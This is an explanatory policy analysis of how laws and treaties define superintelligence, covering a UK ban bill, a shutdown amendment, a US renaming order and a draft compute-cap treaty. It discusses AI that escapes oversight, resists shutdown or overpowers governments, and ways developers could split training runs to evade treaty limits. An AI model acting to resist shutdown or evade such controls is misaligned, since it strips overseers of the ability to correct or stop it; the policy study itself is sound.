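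The list of authorities also leaves out Parliament, the courts and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It doesn't specify whether a system must be able to defeat all four listed authorities or only one. A court would probably accept one, since a system that could disable the armed forces would endanger the country even if it couldn't defeat the police.

The threshold is much lower than in the US ban's alternative test, which concerns the disempowerment of humanity. Defeating one country's authorities is enough, and the system does not have to plan the attack itself.

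### Proving a capability before anyone uses it

A prosecutor would have to show that a system could defeat the state without letting the system try. Examiners could build a copy of a police network and let the system attack the copy. If it broke in, they would know that it could hack the network, but not whether real officers would recover within an hour using spare radios and paper maps. Testing whether it could talk a general into disobeying orders would be even harder.

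Whether a model counts as a superintelligence under the bill also depends on the defences it faces. A model that could disable police communications in March might fail in June because engineers had fixed the software. It would then stop being a superintelligence, although its abilities had not changed. Developers could not easily predict this, because governments keep the details of military networks secret.

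For the same reason, the wording would need changes before other countries could use it. Iceland has no army, so a system that could overwhelm its authorities might not be able to overwhelm those of the United States. A treaty would have to specify whose authorities count. The bill would oblige ministers to seek a worldwide ban, partly because its own offences do not apply to work done wholly abroad, even if a laboratory in California built a system that threatened Britain.

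Under the bill, inspectors could demand access to a model, run their own evaluation, and forbid the company to watch or to keep the detailed results. Like the private test questions that Burnell and colleagues want, this secrecy would make cheating harder but leave honest developers less able to check their own models in advance.

### How much the precursor rules carry

Most of the draft bill's practical effect comes from its rules on "precursors", which apply before a superintelligence exists. The bill divides precursors into three groups and requires ministers to start with the examples in the middle column.

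| Precursor | What ministers must include | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Resource: a measurable input that is essential to building superintelligence | Computing capacity designed mainly for AI | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much they use and, where known, why |
| Skill: an ability whose growth suggests that superintelligence is near | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology | Developers must take precautions against improving it |
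| Accelerant: a research goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible | Automated AI research and development | Anyone who intentionally pursues it commits an offence |

The draft provides for monitoring computing power but sets no limit on it, so the restrictions on development come from the rules about skills and accelerants. A system counts as having a skill only if it can use that skill "independently", without meaningful human direction. Merely paying for the servers, or typing what the system says to type, does not count as direction. The required precautions include filtering training data and not rewarding the skill during training.

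The most serious offence is to develop a superintelligence, or facilitate its development, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also order the model destroyed unless investigators needed it as evidence. The same penalties apply to people who intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligence. These rules bind the Crown, so a British intelligence agency could not build one either.

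"Facilitating" covers far more than the definition of superintelligence does, because it includes any activity designed to produce a material improvement in one of the listed skills. Suppose a security company trains an AI agent to find weaknesses in banks' computers, and the number of practice networks the agent can break into rises from three of 20 to nine. If a qualified expert would call that a meaningful increase, the engineers might face life imprisonment, even though the agent was far from being able to defeat the army. The draft excludes good intentions as a defence, so it would not help the engineers to show that they wanted to protect banks.

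The rule on acquiring money could apply to even more ordinary products, because it covers the ability to obtain enough revenue to buy "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". A trading program that earned £50 a month could rent a small server, so on a literal reading its designers would facilitate superintelligence by making the program more profitable. Setting a minimum sum would solve much of this problem.

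Two presumptions would help a prosecutor who relied on recklessness. If someone's work had materially improved a listed skill, the court would presume a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence. If the person had also broken the rules on precautions in a way that contributed to the risk, that would establish recklessness unless other evidence contradicted it. The trial would then depend largely on what counts as a "material improvement". Experts could at least compare the system's test results before and after training, which is easier than estimating whether it could overthrow the government.

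The offence of automating AI research addresses how much human involvement is enough, which Ball and Tegmark left open. The draft covers research in which an AI sets or materially influences the goals, designs or methods, unless a person has specified or approved them before each material stage. An engineer who started the process on Friday and read a summary on Monday would break the rule if the AI had chosen new methods over the weekend. If she approved each new design in advance, she would probably comply, even if she understood little of it. The meaning of "material stage" is open to argument, but the Sanders and Casar bill does not define recursive self-improvement at all.

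The UK draft is also less severe than the US ban in that its offences mostly concern making systems better at the listed skills, whereas the US bill would outlaw systems that already display a precursor trait. A British bank could therefore keep using an existing model that is good at hacking. Ministers could still order the model's operator to restrict it for up to six months at a time if they reasonably believed the skill was approaching a dangerous level.

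The law has to work before any system fully meets the definition, because such a system might be able to stop the police from enforcing the ban. But the precursor rules largely remove the definition's main advantage, which is that it excludes capable systems that do not threaten the state.

The draft also contains errors that Parliament would need to correct. For example, the penalty clause for ignoring the precautions refers to subsection 13(7), which requires ministers to review their risk assessment, but the offence is in subsection 13(9).

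### The "kill switch" amendment

Sobel had already tried to amend the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored the amendment. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents it as possibly containing the first legal definition of superintelligence, which covers AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

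In the text of the amendment, UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), those words appear only at the end, in a duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies. The reports would have to consider the development of AI that can do all three things, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". Superintelligence is therefore one example within a larger group, and if ministers misjudged whether a system belonged to that group, the only result would be a faulty report.

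Ministers could use the power to shut systems down even if no superintelligence were involved. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important computer network, and that the failure posed a "catastrophic risk", such as large-scale disruption to essential services. The power could therefore apply to a fairly simple AI that crashed the electricity grid's controls.

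The phrase about national security, oversight and stability would make a much narrower definition than the one in Sobel's later bill, because a system would have to meet all three conditions.

| Invented system | Sobel's bill | The amendment's three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Can cripple military networks, but only when a person directs each attack | Probably covered | Not covered, because it does not act autonomously |
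| Can escape oversight and disable British police networks by itself, with little effect abroad | Covered if the damage is serious | Probably not covered, because international stability would survive |
| Can escape oversight and disable the armed forces of several nuclear powers, including the UK, by itself | Covered | Covered |
| Outperforms experts at nearly everything but cannot get past the authorities | Not covered | Not covered |

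The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June. Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, supported it, but she described superintelligence as AI whose capabilities surpass those "of any human", a capability-based definition that is not in the amendment. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government's bill already let ministers give orders to regulated organisations when a threat to their networks endangered national security. According to Hansard, such an order could require an organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. Sobel did not push his amendment to a vote.

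Two members of the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, then proposed a similar clause with the same three conditions. Their version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), adds duties for AI providers and prison sentences of up to two years for failing to prepare for a shutdown order. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net". The new clause would have followed clause 29, but the committee later moved past that point, since UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) starts at clause 37. Grand Committees in the Lords do not hold votes, so supporters of a contested amendment usually have to propose it again at a later stage.

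Kidron proposed a separate clause that would require providers of some AI services to demonstrate that their products cannot do certain things, such as evade shutdown or carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. The government's AI Security Institute would have to approve each product before release. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that a system had a dangerous capability. But nobody can test a system in every possible situation, so the rule's effect would depend on how much evidence the institute considered sufficient.

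### "An entity in its own right"

When Sobel presented his bill in September, he told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool, and that it would improve and copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Out-Law reports that he compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". He had called it "a threat actor in its own right" in a July article for The House, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*.

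His bill requires none of this. A system could meet the definition without improving or copying itself, and it could be a tool. If a hostile general used an obedient AI to disable British defences, that AI would be a superintelligence under the bill. The draft uses "entity" only for legal persons, including "any entity capable of legal liability". Those persons can commit offences, and the AI is always a "system" that they build or run.

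Sobel did not claim that superintelligence would be conscious, and a program can resist shutdown or copy itself without any inner life. But people normally use "rogue" and "in its own right" for someone with a will, so listeners may assume that the system is conscious. In the study by Pauketat and colleagues, people rated an imaginary office assistant as more sentient when they read that it could act independently. MPs who heard only the speech could have concluded that the bill concerned machines with minds, and sceptics about machine minds could have dismissed it for that reason.

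The speech could also matter in court if the bill became law. Since *Pepper v Hart* (1992), British judges have been able to consult parliamentary debates when a statute is ambiguous and a minister or the bill's promoter clearly stated its meaning. A defendant who built an obedient hacking system could quote Sobel to argue that a mere tool is not a superintelligence. The argument would probably fail, because the definition does not mention obedience or independence and so is not ambiguous on that point. Adding "whether or not any person controls the system" to the definition would remove the doubt.

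Sobel bases his case for the ban on the danger of superintelligence rather than the nature of the machine. He argues that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control, so it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. He cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, who has said the best plan is not to build it yet. Sobel accepts that his bill may not produce an international agreement on its own, but thinks it would force the government to face the threat.

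### The government's response

The government will not support the bill. It does not consider a ban the "right approach", although it is exploring narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, so this one will probably fail.

Ministers had already been cautious about the term. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering a written question about powers over superintelligent AI, wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around both AGI and superintelligence, and that the government must take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In January 2026 an answer in the Lords described an ongoing debate about superintelligence "regarding its definition and whether it is achievable" (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent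 AI*, 2026). In February Lord Leong, speaking for the government, told the Lords that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Parliament can define superintelligence without knowing whether it is achievable. A law can prohibit something nobody ever builds, and ControlAI's definition can be applied without settling when or whether machines will surpass people. The uncertainty matters more to whether a ban is worthwhile, since the precursor rules would restrict existing companies even if superintelligence was never built.

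The government would still have to define its terms if "loss of control" replaced "superintelligence". In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked how the technology department defines AI loss of control and whether other departments share the definition. Narayan gave no definition in the reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but described research on AI that might evade human control and up to £27 million for projects on keeping AI systems to their intended goals.

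## The US order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence"

Technology companies had given "superintelligence" several meanings before the US government added its own in September 2026. In *Governance of superintelligence*, an OpenAI post of May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever used the word for future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought that within ten years AI might outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Their proposal depended on distinguishing superintelligence from other AI, because they wanted an international authority to inspect the most powerful projects but argued that weaker systems, including those then on sale, did not need that kind of oversight.

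Meta used the word for something closer to a consumer product. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" but did not define it. He promised everyone a personal version that "helps you achieve your goals" and helps you be a better friend. The letter sets no minimum capability, so even a calendar app that remembers birthdays could partly fit this description. Meta also uses the word in its older sense. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the company's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, on superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang doubts people could control it.

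Microsoft's version is "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, described this in November 2025 as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". He expects such systems to specialise in fields such as medicine and to act within limits. Bostrom would accept "medical superintelligence", since it names the field, but his definition makes no assumption about whom a system serves. Suleyman makes obedience part of the definition, much as Stephen Fry included loss of control in his. A humanist superintelligence that turned against its users would lose the name but keep all its abilities, so a regulator cannot rely on the name to judge whether the system is safe.

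Suleyman had separately warned that August about "Seemingly Conscious AI", a system that shows the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it experiences anything. He thought developers could build one within two or three years by combining fluent language, a long memory, an empathetic personality and claims about its own feelings. He feared that people would then campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, and he asked companies to design AI without those signs.

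A system can seem conscious without being superintelligent. A companion chatbot that remembered a user's childhood stories and said it missed her could seem conscious even if it could not do algebra. A rule against showing signs of consciousness would also be easier to enforce than a rule about consciousness itself, because an inspector can check whether a chatbot claims to suffer without deciding whether it does.

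### What agencies must write

President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September, a week after he suggested the name at the United Nations. He had also polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order cites no other consultation.

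Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes another clause, under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". Read literally, this might let an agency ignore a letter about "AI", though the law, which overrides the order, still requires agencies to consider significant public comments on proposed rules, whatever words the commenters use.

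Statutes keep their wording. Existing regulations, contracts and grants also keep theirs unless someone amends them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order sets no date for the switch, and agencies have made it unevenly. On 2 October, Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" on the government's AI.gov website and none of "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site was branded SI.gov and no longer used the old term. In December, Giella found a State Department page that introduced an economic programme as a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times.

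The order justifies the new name by arguing that today's frontier systems far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used, and that they do more than imitate parts of human intelligence. According to Stanciuc, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. Trump objected at the UN that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The word can also just mean "made by people," as in "artificial lake."

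Industry leaders went along with the change. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that they signed a separate accord on the same day. Stanciuc posted a page with Trump's signature and lists six executives whose signatures also appear on it, including Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Brockman, who in 2023 had helped to reserve the word for systems well beyond AGI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

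### A bookshop's program as "Super Intelligence"

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the statutory definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Congress adapted that definition from the OECD in 2020. It covers any "machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined objectives", produce "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A second sentence, which Counsel Stack's *Definitions* also reproduces, describes such systems as perceiving an environment, turning what they perceive into a model by automated analysis, and using the model to suggest options.

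An online bookshop's recommendation program fits this description. Suppose the owner wants to sell more books, which is a human-defined objective. The program reads the shop's sales records and finds that, of 200 customers who bought a gardening guide, 60 also bought a certain cookbook and 15 bought a certain thriller. It estimates that the next buyer of the guide has a 30% chance of wanting the cookbook and a 7.5% chance of wanting the thriller, so it displays the cookbook. It has made a prediction and a recommendation, and changed a virtual environment, the web page. The definition sets no minimum level of complexity, so even a simple table of sales can count as a "model".

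The definition fits this program more clearly than it fits a chatbot that writes a poem, because a poem isn't obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The chatbot probably still qualifies, since a language model works by predicting the next piece of text.

The order's reasons concern frontier systems, but its definition has no performance threshold. The table compares this definition with other uses of "superintelligence".

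| Use of the word | Bookshop program | System slightly better than experts in most fields | System far better than experts in nearly all fields, which ignores people's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Meta, "personal" | Unlikely, but no stated minimum | Yes, if it helps its user | No |
| Microsoft, "humanist" | No | Yes, if it serves people | No |
| Executive order, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably |
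| Sanders and Casar, summary of their ban | No | Yes | Yes |

The words "human-defined objectives" leave some doubt about whether the order's definition covers a system that has abandoned the goals people gave it and chosen its own. Its maker could argue that it no longer met the definition, but the argument would probably fail, because the system only has to be able to work toward human-defined objectives. Still, the definition covers the bookshop's program more clearly than it covers the machine that worries supporters of a ban.

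### The draft due on 28 November

The borrowed definition was meant to be temporary. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president proposed legislation with a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", including any changes to the statutory definition of AI. The president can then decide whether to ask Congress to pass it.

No draft appears to have become public by 6 December. Giella's article of that date still gives the order's borrowed definition. Kratsios may have delivered a text privately, since the order does not require him to publish it.

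Wiley expects the draft to build on a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. In it he emphasised economic growth and scientific discovery, described American work on testing models, and argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation. These policy aims give little indication of where he would set a threshold, if he set one.

He could propose replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout federal law, in which case the law would still cover the bookshop's program. Or he could reserve the new term for highly capable systems, which would bring it closer to Bostrom's meaning. But agencies would then need another name for less capable systems, and the order directs them not to use "artificial intelligence".

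Changing section 9401(3) could have side effects because other texts rely on it, including Trump's January 2025 order on American leadership in AI, which defines AI by citing that section. The Supreme Court said in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019) that a statute that refers to another by section number normally adopts the section as it stood when the referring statute was enacted. Statutes that already cite section 9401(3) might therefore keep the broad definition, while later ones would adopt the narrow one. It is less certain how this rule applies to executive orders, since the Court was discussing statutes. Mississippi's bill would be unaffected because its drafters copied the definition's wording instead of citing the section.

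Trump has talked about extending the rule. In October he wrote that the government would soon be "officially BANNING" the old term "in all relevant documents, and everything else", according to Inside the Suits. On 28 November, the day the draft was due, he criticised the Fox News journalist Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence", the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). A president can tell agencies what to write, but the First Amendment would almost certainly prevent him from forcing a broadcaster to use the term.

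On 4 December he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". He then called the new name "much more accurate". His warning makes more sense for superintelligence in the older sense than for a program that recommends cookbooks.

### Effects in law

Federal documents now call all AI "Super Intelligence", while bills and petitions use nearly the same name for only the most extreme kind. This should rarely matter in court, because a statute's own definition governs. Sanders and Casar define "Artificial Superintelligence" in their bill, so a spam filter would not become illegal just because the Department of Energy called it SI. Wiley likewise says that existing law covers the same technologies as before until Congress amends it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

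Contracts and official forms are more likely to cause trouble. Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. Suppose an agency asks a supplier whether it uses "SI" to sort job applications. A supplier that uses a simple scoring program might assume the question is about superhuman machines and answer no, which would be false under the order's definition.

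A renewed contract could have a different problem if it kept an old clause on "AI" and included a new one on "SI". Courts often presume that different words in the same document mean different things, so the supplier could argue that the new clause covers only advanced systems. A sentence saying that the two terms mean the same thing would prevent the dispute.

The name could also influence how judges read a statute that used "superintelligence" without defining it. Such a statute is a realistic possibility, since many of the AI texts that Weitzel collected do not define AI. A judge would look for the ordinary meaning, and several years of the name's use on federal websites would be some evidence that the word covers all AI. An opposing lawyer could reply that the industry writes the term as one word, without capitals, and means something much narrower.

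The order has also made executives' boasts less useful as evidence. Three days after Trump signed it, Elon Musk wrote that "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" was acing accounting tests, and Michael Dell had already announced a product under the heading "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence". Under a ban on superintelligence, a prosecutor might once have presented such statements as admissions, but an executive can now answer that he was using the government's name for any kind of AI, including a recommendation program.

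### Effects on public debate and diplomacy

The double meaning matters more outside court, because politicians and voters do not usually have a definition in front of them. On 6 November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". As his order uses the term, he was supporting an industry, but as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence uses it, he was supporting what its signatories want to prohibit. In early December, Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. The two men disagree about AI policy, but a voter who heard only those remarks would think they disagreed about the same technology.

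Campaigners for a ban may lose more from this than their opponents. Casar has said his bill would not pause all AI, but to someone who learned the word from SI.gov, a "superintelligence ban" sounds like a ban on AI, including the software at her bank. Pollsters will also need to word their questions carefully. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll asked about "Superhuman AI" and explained the term, which would avoid most of the confusion now. The US bills' longer term, "artificial superintelligence", also helps, although speakers often shorten it.

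The new vocabulary can also distort the record of past policy. Inside the Suits points out that the White House fact sheet refers to the previous administration's "SI policies". The Biden administration called them policies on AI. A historian who took the new phrase literally might think that Biden had a programme on machines that surpass humans.

The names of new bodies have the same effect. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Giella, who calls it a task force, describes its recent guidance as being about AI compliance, although the name suggests a unit for dealing with superhuman machines.

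Misunderstandings between governments could have worse consequences. Trump told the CBS programme 60 Minutes in November that China's president, Xi Jinping, was "all in to SI, as I call it". If he meant that China is investing heavily in AI, this was already well known. But a listener who thought he meant that China was racing to build superintelligence could take the remark as an intelligence disclosure, which might persuade another government to start its own project. The order's capital letters and extra space can't be heard in speech, and they disappear in Chinese, which has no capital letters or spaces between words.

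Kratsios's argument against new international bodies is similarly ambiguous if his subject is "SI", the term in Wiley's summary of the speech. A government can reasonably oppose a world regulator for all AI and still accept one for superintelligence. A diplomat using the order's vocabulary would need another term to state that position. Treaty negotiators could write a definition, as legislators do, but only after governments had agreed on what to negotiate about.

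### Supporters, critics and machine rights

Guy Zidkia, chief executive of mylo AI, supports the name and told Giella that it "acknowledges the direction" of a revolution already under way. He also defined superintelligence as intelligence that surpasses the best human minds "across virtually every field". This definition is close to Bostrom's and excludes nearly everything the order covers, so his argument would better support using the name for the systems he expects than for those agencies use now.

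Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that from next year Congress would not call AI "SI", except when discussing a frontier model at or "close to" "the high bar of super intelligence". His exception restores a threshold for using the term, although people could argue about whether the leading models of late 2026 are "close to" it. Trump has called people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", which makes the choice of term a sign of political loyalty. A Democrat may now avoid "super intelligence" and a Republican may use it, regardless of what either thinks AI can do.

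The conservative magazine The New American raised a different objection. In *From AI to "Super Intelligence"*, Kyrylenko (2026) treated the new name as a possible step toward rights for machines, and asked in the headline whether these would come next. Kyrylenko also pointed out that major technology companies were adopting the same language.

The order gives little support to that reading. It grants nothing to any machine, and its definition describes a "machine-based system" that works toward objectives set by people, a description that fits a tool. "Super" refers to ability, and greater ability does not imply feeling or legal personhood.

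The name could still affect how people imagine the technology. "Artificial" reminds readers that people made it, while "Super Intelligence" could as easily be the name of a being. Pauketat and colleagues found that how a machine is described can lead people to assume it is sentient, but they did not test names. Suleyman worries that what products do, such as claiming to have feelings, could lead people to demand AI rights. A chatbot that begged users not to delete it would probably increase those demands more than the new name would.

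The borrowed definition would even help a state that wanted to deny rights to machines. Idaho's law, for example, denies personhood to "artificial intelligence". If someone argued that the law didn't cover a "Super Intelligence" because it was a different kind of entity, the state could reply that the president's order gives the two terms the same meaning. That reply would be weaker if Congress defined "Super Intelligence" separately, though an Idaho court would still have to apply the words of Idaho's statute.

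## A draft treaty that limits computing power instead

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted a treaty against superintelligence that inspectors could mostly enforce without deciding whether any system is superintelligent. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. They offered it as one way governments could carry out the prohibition the Statement on Superintelligence had called for a month earlier. A shorter version, without the treaty's text, appeared in the 2026 conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

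*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, also has a text similar to MIRI's, titled *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its writers call it an illustration and acknowledge that they are "not well-versed in international law".

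### A definition in words and limits in numbers

Under Article I of the MIRI draft, governments promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means". Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition is based on effects, like the alternative test in the Sanders and Casar bill, but its threshold is higher because the bill's summary refers to disempowering humanity, not destroying it. The difference may be small in practice, since a system that could overpower every government could probably also destroy humanity.

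The report's introduction uses another definition, AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". A system that was superb at warfare and biology but wrote poor music would not meet that definition but could still meet the one in Article II.

Neither definition gives inspectors anything to measure. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a trained system can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it. They therefore limit computing power as a proxy, and the draft presumes that any unauthorised project above the training limits aims at superintelligence.

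| Activity | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training run | More than 10²² FLOP | Needs approval in advance and may be monitored |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the capacity of 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The limit on chips therefore makes it impractical to carry out a prohibited training run in secret, although a small unauthorised run would still be possible.

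Someone might try to avoid the limit by spreading chips across several rooms. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, work on the same job, or are in machines whose connections to each other total more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet connections.

To get approval for a training run above 10²² FLOP, a government would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list, and an international technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

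### Two training runs compared

A standard estimate of training compute is C = 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations for each parameter and token. Predicting the next token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

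Suppose a university trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. If a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 100 times as much.

| Rule | Threshold | University's model (6 × 10²²) | Company's model (6.3 × 10²⁴) |
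|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, approval | 10²² | Needs approval | Exceeds this threshold too |
| MIRI draft, prohibition | 10²⁴ | Not prohibited | Prohibited |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Below | Below |
| California's SB-53, "frontier model" | 10²⁶ | Below | Below |

The company's model is about the size of Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. The draft treaty would prohibit anyone from training another like it. The EU would not presume that it posed a systemic risk, and California would not count it as a frontier model. California's law mainly requires companies to be open about their most powerful models. The treaty is the most severe of the three rules, and its threshold is the lowest because it is meant to stop development before anyone builds something dangerous. Scher and colleagues do not know how much computing that would take, so they chose a figure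 slightly below the amount used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025.

They estimate that 50 to 100 existing models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, partly because anyone can download many of them and no government could recall every copy. But developers could not improve them much. With 10²³ FLOP, a model of 70 billion parameters could train on about 240 billion more tokens, 1.6% as many as in its original training run.

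The draft treaty's definition of a training run does not combine successive runs, so a developer could divide 9 × 10²³ FLOP of further training into 100 runs of 9 × 10²¹, none of which would need approval. California's threshold includes the computing for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Inspectors might argue that the 100 runs were really one, but a rule like California's would make clear that they count together.

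### What rival governments could check

Suppose one government believes that superintelligence requires consciousness and that no computer can be conscious, while another expects superintelligence within five years. They might never agree on whether a particular model is close to superintelligence, but they could agree on how many chips a data centre contains.

A building with 1,000 H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would perform 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ = 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days (2.6 million seconds). That is enough for a prohibited run, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. Both governments could do this calculation whatever they thought about machine minds.

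The operator might have spent the month using the chips to answer customers' questions, which the training limits allow. Inspectors could rerun some of the operator's declared jobs and compare the results, or measure how much power the building used. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections than running one, so the company could still serve its customers but not train a new model.

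The commentary accompanying the draft cites a 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. One purpose was to hinder the development of bombs that could destroy cities, but the negotiators did not have to define such a bomb. Scher and colleagues favour numerical caps because they prevent disputes over how to interpret words.

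Cheating would still be possible. Intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with the capacity of 10,000 H100s from its size and power use, but finding clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Governments would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would have to approve each of these inspections unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would still depend heavily on its own intelligence agencies.

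Governments could agree on how to measure computing power and still disagree on a limit. A government that thinks superintelligence is impossible would see a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP as a large burden with little benefit, even if it trusted every measurement.

### Research that nobody can count in FLOP

The treaty also restricts research, because a better training method can have the same effect as more chips. Restricted research includes better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from publishing or teaching research that the technical body prohibits outright.

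These provisions still depend on how superintelligence is defined. Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI", and improvements that would significantly increase capabilities "toward superintelligent performance". Suppose a hospital laboratory discovers how to train a cancer-detection model with half the usual data, and the method works equally well for chatbots. Research on medical diagnosis is allowed if it does not advance general abilities, but this discovery advances both. Two governments with different ideas of superintelligence could easily disagree about whether the laboratory may publish.

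A division of the technical body would decide such cases, and researchers could ask it for a ruling in advance. This would give them clearer notice than the treaty's wording alone, but the rulings would depend on officials' judgement. The draft therefore moves much of the argument about superintelligence from data centres to research rather than ending it.

### Better algorithms and METR's analysis

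The draft treaty restricts research because developers keep learning to do more with less computing power, which would weaken any limit on it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If 16 H100s is the largest cluster that governments can safely leave unmonitored today, the equivalent would be about five H100s after one year and two after two years. After three years it would be less than one, so governments would have to monitor individual chips.

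Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. To address this, the treaty would restrict research, allow only approved methods in larger runs and lower the thresholds when necessary. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty might fail if someone found an approach to AI that needed far less computing.

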